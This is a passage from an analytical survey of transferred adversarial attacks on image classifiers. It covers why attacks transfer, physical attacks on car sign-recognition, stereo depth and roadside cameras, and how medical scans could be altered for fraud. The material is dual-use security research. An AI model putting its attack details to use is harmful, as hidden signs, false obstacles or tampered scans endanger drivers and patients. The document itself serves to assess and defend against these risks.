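To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used a targeted attack on the CIFAR-10 training images. They altered each image so that an ordinary network assigned it to a wrong class, then changed its label to that class. For example, a slightly altered image of a dog that the network classified as a cat was labelled "cat", although it still looked like a dog. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

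With wrong classes chosen at random, the new network was 63.3% accurate, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, each class had a fixed wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled cats. A network that learned from the visible shapes would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong, but the new network was still 43.7% accurate. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the two results were 87.9% and 64.4%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to classify normal photographs.

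Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got lower accuracies of 46.8% and 21.9%, so the size of the effect depends on the details of the experiment. They also suggest that many non-robust features are small parts of visible patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than hidden quirks of the dataset. To test this, they rebuilt the test images to contain only features that an adversarially trained network used. Networks trained with fixed wrong labels were 11% to 14% accurate on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images, barely better than guessing. On nine-class ImageNet, accuracy was 22% to 24%, about twice the rate for guessing, which supports the idea better.

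In the key experiment for transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50, using the fixed wrong labels. The designs that learned most from these images were also, when trained normally, the ones fooled most often by attacks from the ResNet-50. Shared features would produce this result, but five designs and one surrogate are too few to show how accurately it would predict transfer to a new model.

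Non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built perturbations designed not to transfer and found that a network couldn't learn a good classifier from them. This result also supports the link between shared features and transfer.

The relabelling experiment has little practical value for predicting transfer, because the tester would need to know the target's design and train a new network of that design. With the same effort, they could train one normally and measure how often attacks fool it.

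### Superposition

A hidden layer represents an image as a list of numbers, and features often correspond to directions in the space of such lists. If a layer has more features than numbers, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature partly activates or suppresses others. This arrangement is called *superposition*. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from a list of 512 numbers.

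Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that attacks exploit this interference. They began with a small linear network whose input lists the evidence for each class. The correct answer is the class with the most evidence. If the attacker may make a change of limited overall size, the best perturbation for raising the score of class k relative to class j is

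δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Here Wₑ is the matrix that turns the input into the hidden layer, wⱼ and wₖ are the directions along which the network computes the two classes' scores, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

For example, suppose a network stores four classes in two hidden numbers. A points right, B up, C left and D down, so evidence for C cancels evidence for A, and evidence for D cancels evidence for B. An input with evidence of 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 each for C and D gives A a score of 0.7 and B a score of 0.3. According to the formula, the attacker should lower A and D and raise B and C, all by the same amount. A change of 0.15 to each brings A's score down to 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.4 and B's up to 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.6. The network then classifies the input as B, although the input still contains more evidence for A. With four hidden numbers, each class could have its own direction, and the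 network would still classify the altered input as A.

Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the formula with perturbations found by PGD. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It averaged 0.97 for six classes stored in two numbers and 0.92 for 90 classes stored in 30 numbers, compared with about zero for random directions.

This close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, which PGD would roughly follow with or without superposition. Stevinson and colleagues got a more convincing result when they removed the superposition by making the hidden layer as wide as the number of classes. They then found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts.

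They also tested transfer between small networks trained from different random starting points, using 45 pairs for each kind of data. When the evidence for different classes was independent, the networks arranged their features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to appear in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours often appeared together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. Rotating the whole arrangement doesn't affect transfer, because the most effective change to the input stays the same.

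These transfer rates come only from the synthetic task, in which all the networks had the same design. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether superposition predicts the form of an attack on image classifiers. They added a narrow layer to vision transformers just before the final scores. They then used the directions of the classes in that layer to predict how an attack would shift the scores of classes other than the original and the target.

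On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two numbers and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. But the two-number network was only 58.7% accurate on clean images, compared with 89.3% for the ten-number network, so few people would use the one whose shifts were predicted better.

Superposition can also occur without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, made the transformers use fewer dimensions. As the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause. It is still unknown how well superposition predicts transfer between ordinary image classifiers, and measuring it this way requires the weights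 of the target's final layer.

### Gradient alignment

A more direct approach is to compare the two models' gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, treat the target's loss as a straight line near the image. If the attack changes the image by an overall distance ε in the direction of the surrogate's gradient, then

increase in the target's loss ≈ ε · (size of the target's gradient) · cos θ

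where θ is the angle between the gradients of the surrogate and the target. In a white-box attack, the gradients are the same and cos θ is 1. For a transferred attack, cos θ is therefore the fraction of the white-box damage that carries over. In the linear stop-sign example, weights that agree in sign on 90% of the pixels give a cosine of 0.8, so the transferred attack did 80% of the white-box damage.

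Demontis and colleagues tested this measure, known as *gradient alignment*, on handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware. Their models ranged from linear classifiers to small neural networks, and they trained surrogates and targets on separate data. When a surrogate and target were better aligned, their perturbations were more similar and the transferred attacks came closer to white-box performance. Both correlations were statistically significant.

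The measure takes little compute, since it requires only one gradient from each model per image and no attack. It doesn't give the success rate on its own, because an attack does more damage to a target with larger gradients, even at the same angle. The approximation is also less reliable for deep networks, whose gradients can change a lot within the perturbation budget. As Demontis and colleagues point out, an attacker without access to the target also can't measure alignment directly.

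The researchers did find some properties of good surrogates that don't depend on the target. Simpler models, trained with stronger penalties on complexity, usually made better surrogates for these attacks. Their loss also varied less when the researchers retrained them on different data. Even with a fifth of the training data, such surrogates produced attacks that transferred about as well.

### Slightly robust surrogates

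Adversarial training also makes a surrogate smoother, and a small amount can greatly improve transfer. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) built targeted attacks on versions of ResNet-50 trained with perturbations of different sizes. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. The table gives the percentage of images that each target model assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

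| Training budget of the surrogate | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0 | 77.9 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 78.8 | 84.0 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

The training budgets limit the total (Euclidean) size of the change, not the change per pixel. A budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a standard ImageNet input, changes each colour value by less than a tenth of a brightness step.

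The best amount of robustness in a surrogate depends on the target. Among the three surrogates in the table, the one trained with a budget of 0.1 worked best against the convolutional networks, and the one with a budget of 1 against the transformers. Much stronger training made the attacks less successful on ordinary targets, which may explain why Djilani and colleagues found that a defended surrogate weakened attacks on an undefended ResNet-50.

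Springer and colleagues suggest that slightly robust networks share more features with other networks. To test this, they altered 990 images so that each produced nearly the same activations in the surrogate's last hidden layer as a chosen target image. They compared the activations for the altered and target images in other networks. For VGG-16, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.53 with a training budget of 0.1 and 0.33 again with a budget of 5. ViT showed a similar pattern, with much lower similarities. These similarities rise and fall as transfer does, but both measurements use attacks from the same surrogates, so anything that generally makes attacks transfer better could raise both.

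Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the rise and fall as a trade-off between two effects of adversarial training. It makes the surrogate's loss smoother, which helps transfer, but makes the surrogate's gradients less like those of ordinary models. At small training budgets, smoothness improves quickly and the gradients change only slightly. At larger budgets, smoothness improves little further while the gradients continue to diverge. The researchers measured both trends on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

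They also derive a lower bound on transfer that rises as the gradients become more similar. The bound uses the least similar gradients found for any image, so it is better for explaining the direction of the effect than for calculating a success rate.

Results with other training methods support the trade-off. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 4/255, PGD attacks built on an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 surrogate fooled VGG-16 on 42.3% of images. Training the surrogate with a combination of two smoothing methods raised this rate to 70.1%. Heavy use of CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, lowered it to 10.8%. Two surrogates with the same design can therefore lead to very different estimates of the same target's vulnerability.

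It's still unclear how well this advice works outside the laboratory. Yechao Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier large study of real-world conditions that found no strong link between transfer and either adversarial training or data augmentation. The study concluded that trial and error was the only effective way to find a good surrogate.

### Similarity between networks

The similarity of two networks' internal activity may also predict transfer. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures this similarity between a layer in one network and a layer in the other. It runs the same images through both networks, calculates how similar each layer's activations are for every pair of images, and compares the two sets of results. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high if the same pairs of images produce similar activations in both layers.

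*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared 20 convolutional networks in this way. Whole-network similarity ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57. Standard correlation measures showed no consistent relationship between similarity and transfer, and a variant that compared only layers at similar depths did no better.

They then trained a decision tree, a model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its inputs, to predict the success rate of transferred attacks from the similarity score and the number of layers in each network. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within one percentage point of the true rate.

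| Type of attack | Accurate predictions, targeted | Accurate predictions, untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 96.1% | 73.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 91.4% | 71.1% |
| White-box | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| All attacks | 8.1% | 3.6% |

Carlini–Wagner attacks use the surrogate's gradients to search for the smallest perturbation that works. The high figures apply only to these attacks and to black-box attacks. For white-box attacks as a group, the tree had a larger squared error than always predicting the average would have had.

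Even the successful predictions may have little to do with similarity. The transfer rates for the two successful groups varied by only about three percentage points between networks. The tree did much better than guessing the average, but it could have done so by learning which targets were easy to fool. The number of layers nearly identifies each network, and Klause and Bunzel divided the data at random, so the same networks appeared in both training and testing.

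Near-duplicates may have helped the tree too. The targeted black-box and Carlini–Wagner groups each contain two attacks with almost the same average success rate, and the tree's inputs didn't include the attack's name. If Klause and Bunzel combined each group's two attacks before splitting the data, most test cases had a near-copy in the training set. A fairer test would hold out every pair that includes certain networks and check whether the similarity score improves on layer counts alone.

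Attacks succeeded about 87% of the time on the networks they were built on, but several averaged 92% to 94% on other networks. Attacks usually succeed less often on other networks, so something other than the attacks may have caused many of the errors.

A more basic problem with using internal similarity, as *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) points out, is that two networks can compute exactly the same function with different internal representations, and every attack on the input image then transfers perfectly. Rotating a representation doesn't affect CKA, but other harmless changes do. In a ReLU network, for example, one could multiply each unit's output by a different positive number and reverse this in the next layer. This would change the network's CKA score with another network but not its answers, so a low score is not evidence of safety.

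### Comparing the predictors

The studies used different models, attacks and definitions of success, so their results can't be used to rank the predictors. The table compares what each predictor requires and how well researchers have tested it.

| Predictor | What to measure | Access to the target | Evidence that it predicts transfer | Connection to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction score | Surrogate's loss with parts of the perturbation removed | None | Identifies plain PGD as the weakest attack, but ranks better attacks less reliably | Depends on curvature, like smoothness |
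| Non-robust features | Accuracy of the target's design after training on relabelled images | Its design | A trend across five designs with one surrogate | Shared features could align gradients |
| Superposition | Angles between class directions in both models | Final-layer weights | Strong in small synthetic networks, untested for transfer between image classifiers | Shared geometry could align gradients |
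| Gradient alignment | Angle between the two models' gradients | Gradients | Significant correlations, mostly for small models | Could reflect shared features or geometry |
| Surrogate smoothness | Curvature of the surrogate's loss | None | Smoother surrogates often help, but too much adversarial training hurts | Limits the size of interactions |
| CKA similarity | Activations of both models on the same images | Internal activations | Accurate for two groups of attacks, poor for the rest, with the same networks in training and testing | Can miss vulnerabilities that models share |

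Interaction scores and smoothness are closely related. In the quadratic approximation described earlier, the total interaction, δᵀHδ, can't exceed the largest curvature of the loss multiplied by the squared length of δ. Yechao Zhang and colleagues measure smoothness by averaging that largest curvature over many images. A smoother surrogate therefore tends to produce smaller interactions, whatever the attack.

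However, neither measure takes the target into account. Strong adversarial training can reduce the curvature further while making the surrogate's gradients less aligned with those of an ordinary target, so an interaction score might improve even as the attack transfers less well. Combining the score with a measure of gradient alignment could solve this problem, but only for a tester who can obtain the target's gradients.

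Non-robust features and superposition may explain why gradients align. Ilyas and colleagues attribute brittleness to patterns in the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or brittle depending on how the network stores it. Both can be right, because the relabelling experiment shows that brittle patterns in real images are useful for classification, and the synthetic experiment shows that a network can become vulnerable just by compressing its features.

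A tester with access to the target's gradients can skip these predictors and attack the target directly. The predictors could still save time when there are hundreds of possible surrogates. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes using CKA to choose among them but does not test the idea. A supplier who won't share the model could calculate the similarity scores privately and send them to the tester, but could just as easily run the tester's attacked images through the model and report how many it misclassified.

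## Which vehicle perception systems are exposed?

Researchers have fooled vehicle systems that read signs, follow lanes, detect objects and estimate distance, but mostly in research models or open-source software. In the first large-scale test on production cars, transferred attacks hid a traffic sign in only two of 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. Attacks that exploit how a sensor works need no surrogate, and some have fooled commercial hardware.

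An attacker on the road usually can't edit the image file, so they change the scene with a sticker, a poster, an object or a light. Printing and photographing a change of a few brightness steps would usually erase it, so physical attacks tend to use strong, visible patterns in a limited area. Success rates at a budget of 16/255 are therefore a poor guide to how well physical attacks work.

Attacks usually target the *object detector*, which draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a confidence score. The system ignores any box that scores below a threshold. A *hiding attack* lowers a real object's score below the threshold, and an *appearing attack* makes the detector report an object that isn't there.

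### Research models and simulated driving

Many vehicles combine cameras with radar or with lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses. This combination, called *fusion*, should make attacks harder because the attacker has to fool more than one sensor. But the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2021 attack in which Cao and colleagues 3D-printed objects that fooled the camera and the lidar together. The objects evaded every fusion detector in the test.

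The survey also covers a 2022 attack in which Hallyburton and colleagues used false laser signals to fool all eight algorithms they tried, without access to the models' internals. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reports that three of the eight used lidar alone and five combined it with a camera. The attack worked on the combined systems because the false lidar points were consistent with the camera image.

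An attack on one sensor can disrupt a perception system that uses several. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five algorithms that combine a camera with radar. Moderate changes to the camera's input severely degraded object detection and distance estimates, even though the radar was meant to correct such errors.

Many attacks on fusion assume white-box access, which *Agent-OBJ* (2026) criticises as unrealistic. Its own method designs objects using only the detectors' confidence scores, and the objects transferred between camera-only and camera–lidar systems. Most outsiders wouldn't have even those scores, since cars don't normally display them, so they would probably have to design the object on other models and rely on transfer.

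In the most elaborate attack, described in *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker's vehicle drives ahead of a self-driving vehicle and displays patterns prepared in advance. In a driving simulator, the attack led the self-driving vehicle to a destination the attacker chose on 34 of 39 routes, while both vehicles obeyed traffic lights and stop signs. The physical version used a small model car, so it is unclear whether the attack would work on a full-size vehicle with several sensors.

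### Open-source driver assistance and lane keeping

OpenPilot is open-source software that can steer a car and control its speed. An attacker can download it and build an attack with full access, so the attack doesn't need to transfer from another model. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) found OpenPilot highly susceptible to patches aimed at its cruise control and lane centring. OpenPilot often failed to detect the vehicle in front at close range. It also controlled speed aggressively and unsafely without an attack, so a tester has to measure normal driving first to know how much harm the attack adds.

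Lane keeping is a promising target because its output feeds directly into the steering. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an experiment by Sato and colleagues in which road patches that looked like ordinary dirt made lane-centring systems leave their lane within a driver's reaction time. Gupta and Passerone review other work in which posters on the road made camera-based detectors report obstacles that didn't exist. The posters worked across several detectors and scenes, and the researchers confirmed the effect in physical tests.

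### Production cars that read traffic signs

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that signs designed without access to a commercial sign-reading system could fool it consistently in real driving conditions. This result covers only one system, so it doesn't show how common the weakness is.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Ningfei Wang, Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They don't say which four, but they name five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two of the tested cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits; one does both.

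The researchers chose three hiding attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, which had already transferred between models in physical tests. The original code wasn't public, so they rebuilt the attacks with two object detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, as surrogates. They printed the attacks as stickers, put them on stop signs and 25 mph signs in an empty rooftop car park, and drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver would need it. Without stickers, every car displayed every sign.

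| Car and sign | Did the car still remember a sign after 60 seconds? | Attacks that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The two successful attacks worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The gap is partly due to different definitions of success, since the original papers generally averaged results over individual video frames from research models, whereas Ningfei Wang and colleagues judged whole drives.

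The published transfer rates did not predict which attack would work. FTE had the highest rate, at 89.8%, and its inventors had used it to fool an unnamed commercial car, but it hid none of the signs in this test. RP₂ had the lowest, at 18.9%, yet it hid the stop sign from car 2 every time when built on Faster R-CNN, though it failed when built on YOLOv5. SIB worked on the same car when built on YOLOv5 but not on Faster R-CNN. A tester using one attack and one surrogate model could easily have missed the weakness.

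The failures are limited evidence of safety, because three failures in three independent runs are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The low speed also gave the cars far more time to detect the sign at least once. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign at 5 mph, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph.

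Ningfei Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it includes all sales by five brands, while the researchers tested only one model from each of four brands. Different models from the same brand may use different cameras or software.

### How remembering signs changes the outcome

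Three of the four cars (Cars 2, 3 and 4) kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past its location. When the researchers showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot, these three responded as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps an object for less than three seconds after the detector loses it.

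With this kind of memory, a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach, because one successful detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. An appearing attack has to work only once. Suppose the approach contains m periods, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in each with probability f. If the periods are independent, then

chance of hiding a real sign = fᵐ

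chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

For an approach with five such periods, the chances are as follows.

| Success in each period | Hiding a real sign | Creating a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 59.0% | more than 99.9% |

In practice, the periods aren't independent. A sticker that fools a detector at 20 metres will probably fool it at 18 metres. Hiding attacks should therefore do better than the formula predicts, and appearing attacks should do worse.

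Ningfei Wang and colleagues used a version of this calculation to reassess the three hiding attacks on research models. They measured how often printed stickers hid a stop sign at distances up to 30 metres, then estimated the chance of hiding it for a whole approach at 25 to 35 mph. The transfer figures are averages over six target models.

| Attack | White-box, average per frame | White-box, whole approach | Transferred, average per frame | Transferred, whole approach |
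|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack's success over a whole approach depends more on its success rate at its weakest distance than on its average rate. With white-box access, RP₂ hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, which gave the car many chances to detect it. Oddly, RP₂ succeeds more often over a whole approach after transfer than with white-box access, possibly because a few of the six target models are easy to fool at every distance and raise the average.

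By the same calculation, appearing attacks look much more dangerous than hiding attacks. For SIB, the estimated success rate after transfer is 64.2% for creating a false stop sign and 12.4% for hiding a real one. However, the researchers tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, so appearing attacks, which benefit from memory, have had much less testing on production cars.

Memory alone can't explain the low success rate. All six attacks on Car 1 failed even though it didn't keep signs in memory, and both successful attacks were on a car that did. The cars may use detectors that differ from the surrogates, or process the image in ways that weaken the stickers' effect. The researchers couldn't inspect the software to find out.

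### From a misread frame to a crash

A misread frame is dangerous only if the error lasts long enough to change what the car does. To cause such an error, an adversarial pattern has to survive printing and still work at changing distances and angles and in the available light. Attackers can also make use of lighting. Gupta and Passerone describe reflective patches that have no effect by day but cause a sign-recognition system to make mistakes at night, when the car's headlights illuminate them.

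Next, the error has to survive tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next. A car travelling at 25 mph covers 15 metres in about 1.3 seconds, or about 27 frames for a camera running at 20 frames per second. An attack that hides an object in 70% of those frames would leave it visible in about eight, which may be enough for the tracker to follow it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites work in which attacks with misdetection rates above 70% had no effect once the researchers included tracking, planning and control.

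On a public road, a car that combines its camera with a map might resist hiding attacks better than the rooftop test suggests, because the map might supply a sign that the camera misses. The signs in that test were temporary, so no map could have contained them. But Ningfei Wang and colleagues found evidence of camera-based sign recognition for 13 brands, and for 12 of them, the manuals and websites the researchers checked mention only cameras. These cars may still use maps, but a buyer shouldn't assume that they do.

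Other sensors can provide a check on the camera, but the fusion experiments show that a system may rely on the wrong sensor when their readings conflict. Radar and lidar are also little help with the text on a sign, because the important information is in the camera image.

Planning software then determines how the vehicle responds. It may slow the vehicle for an uncertain object or ignore one that appears for a single frame. Braking less readily for brief detections protects against false obstacles but makes real ones easier to hide. The later stages can therefore make an attack less or more harmful, depending on the attacker's aim.

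In most production cars, a human driver is the last safeguard. A driver who sees a stop sign can obey it even if the dashboard doesn't show it. This protection is much weaker against a sudden steering error or emergency stop, because the driver may not have time to react. The success rate of an attack that hides a sign therefore can't be compared directly with that of a lane-keeping attack, even on the same car.

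### Attacks that need no surrogate

Stereo cameras estimate distance by finding the same point in pictures from two lenses and measuring how far it shifts between them. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones. A repeating pattern can make the system calculate the wrong distance, because a stripe in one picture may match several in the other and the system may pick the wrong one.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, exploited this with simple repeating patterns and no adversarial machine learning. They tested two traditional matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. At worst, the ZED2 placed obstacles 20 metres too far away or 12 metres too close.

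Bhupathiraju and colleagues also tested the effect on driving. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system behind it judged part of that vehicle to be too close. They report that half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular self-driving framework. They tested speeds of up to 40 km/h only in simulation. The results show that false distances can trigger emergency braking, but not that any particular production car would respond in the same way.

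Striped patches don't always fool stereo systems. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a stereo system tested with a plain repeated pattern on a patch estimated a distance of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7 metres. The details of the pattern and the matching method evidently matter, so one failed attack with stripes wouldn't show that a stereo camera is safe.

The weakness is a safety problem even without an attacker, because fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause similar errors. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and developed a way to detect and suppress ambiguous matches. A test that uses only transferred perturbations could miss this problem, because the error comes from how the system matches the two pictures.

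Flashing lights can similarly disrupt detection. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a car fitted with red and blue emergency lights. With the lights off, four open-source detectors recognised the car with confidence above 0.9. With the lights on, confidence repeatedly dropped below 0.4 for three of them. The effect was mainly a problem in the dark, and adding object tracking didn't solve it.

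Feldman and colleagues used footage from seven commercial driver-assistance systems but didn't test the detection software in any of them. They had no access to Tesla's detector, so they can't say how a Tesla would have interpreted the same footage. Their work was partly a response to 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Driver distraction was a primary cause of those crashes, and the experiment doesn't establish whether flashing lights contributed.

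The researchers reported their findings to the manufacturers and to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. NHTSA replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded inappropriately to emergency lights. Tesla said that its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting security flaws, did not cover "adversarial modifications to the environment".

### The wrapped car and the roadside camera

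In August 2026, security researcher Bill Swearingen demonstrated a patterned car wrap at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas. The wrap targeted a roadside camera made by Flock Safety, whose cameras read number plates and identify vehicles by features such as make and colour. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, in a single test the camera recorded the wrapped Toyota Yaris but apparently didn't classify it as a car.

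A follow-up with the video producer Donut Media was less successful. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera detected the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen said that it saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75%. The camera still detected the car when the pattern covered only the bodywork, and at times the wrap seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

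The wrap test and the stereo study provide very different evidence. The wrap test measured whether a camera detected a vehicle, and the team could change the car after a failed attempt. The stereo study measured distance errors across several systems, then checked whether one of them could cause braking. Neither measured how often an attack would succeed in ordinary traffic.

The wrap also depended on a long search using other models. Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports that Swearingen ran 31.7 million digital tests to find patterns that fool several models, and that he promises his clothing can confuse 11 of them. He said he had beaten every model he had tested, but a pattern that beats one often fails on others. If Flock's detector wasn't among the models he used in the search, the wrap was a transferred attack. The need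 to cover the windows suggests the transfer was weak.

### Malicious use on public roads

None of these vehicle studies documents a malicious attack on a car in traffic, but that is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a missed sign or a sudden stop could look like an ordinary software error. Investigators might not find the cause unless the car had saved its camera footage and the adversarial pattern was still in place.

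The evidence that people are trying to defeat roadside cameras is clearer. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) reports that opponents of Flock's network are testing methods ranging from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns. Simple obstruction requires no knowledge of the camera's software. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) describes a man in Crystal, Minnesota, who blocks a camera's view a few times a week with a sign taped to a roof rake.

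## Which medical imaging systems are exposed?

Transferred attacks can make research models misread retinal photographs, chest X-rays, skin images and tissue slides, in some tests almost every time. No one appears to have published a test of such an attack on a commercial medical device, so the exposure of real products is inferred from research models. Attackers usually need access to the image file, which is a different obstacle from those they face with vision systems on the road.

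### How an attacker could reach the image

A medical scan, unlike a road sign, is digital from the moment the scanner records it. The scanner typically sends the file to a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which passes it to the AI model and the doctor's workstation. Anyone who can alter the file along the way can change each pixel exactly as planned.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that hospitals take images in standard positions with standard exposures, so an attacker doesn't have to allow for odd angles or lighting. Laboratory results with small perturbation budgets are therefore more relevant to medical imaging than to road signs. Those results depend on the altered pixels reaching the model intact, and resizing or compression could weaken the attack.

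Hospitals have many weak points. *Radiology vs. ransomware* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) lists risks at every stage from ordering a scan to writing the report, as well as stolen passwords and infected discs. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reports a recall of one widely used imaging product over a security flaw. *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2021) cites an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers. An attacker who can view these files can't necessarily replace them, but could use copied scans to train a surrogate model.

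According to Healthcare in Europe, the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks on American healthcare organisations in 2025. Those attackers don't need to fool a model to get a ransom. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, said that no published data exist on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically.

There also appears to be no confirmed case of someone altering a medical image to fool a model outside an experiment, though, as with cars, such attacks could have gone unnoticed.

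### Who would want to alter a scan?

The people with the clearest financial motives may already have access to the images. Finlayson and colleagues expected that American insurers would one day require a model to confirm some diagnoses before paying. A dishonest dermatologist could then alter pictures of harmless moles so that the model recommended surgery. A drug company could alter the scans that measure tumours in a clinical trial, and an insurer could hide mild eye disease to avoid paying for treatment. A saboteur or blackmailer would more often have to break in to get access to the images.

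Someone who can alter a scan can often commit a simpler fraud, such as altering the report or the bill, or submitting another patient's scan. But Finlayson and colleagues note that retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images can be as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could detect a swap. A scan with a small perturbation still comes from the right patient. An adversarial attack therefore makes most sense when the fraudster supplies the images but somebody else runs the model and may check the images.

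Much of this argument was a forecast, but AI has since become part of ordinary radiology. *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a single chest scan for which one tool writes its findings into the archive, another posts a risk score to its own worklist, and a third requires a separate login. Attackers now have more automated results to influence. However, later research has shown that the original experiments gave the attacker unusually favourable conditions.

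### The first results on three diagnoses

Finlayson and colleagues trained a classifier for each of three tasks and attacked each one using PGD with a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They generated the transferred attacks on a surrogate, which was a second network of the same design as the classifier. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier labelled correctly.

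| Task | No attack | White-box attack | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs | 91.0 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| Collapsed lung in chest X-rays | 94.9 | 0.0 | 15.1 |
| Melanoma in skin images | 87.6 | 0.0 | 37.9 |

Each task has only two possible answers, so any mistake gives the attacker the answer they want. The usual difficulty of forcing a specific wrong answer therefore gives no protection.

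The surrogate and target had the same design, and both were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on medical images. According to Bortsova and colleagues, the two models also shared training data. An outsider attacking a commercial product might have none of these advantages.

### Pretraining, training data and design

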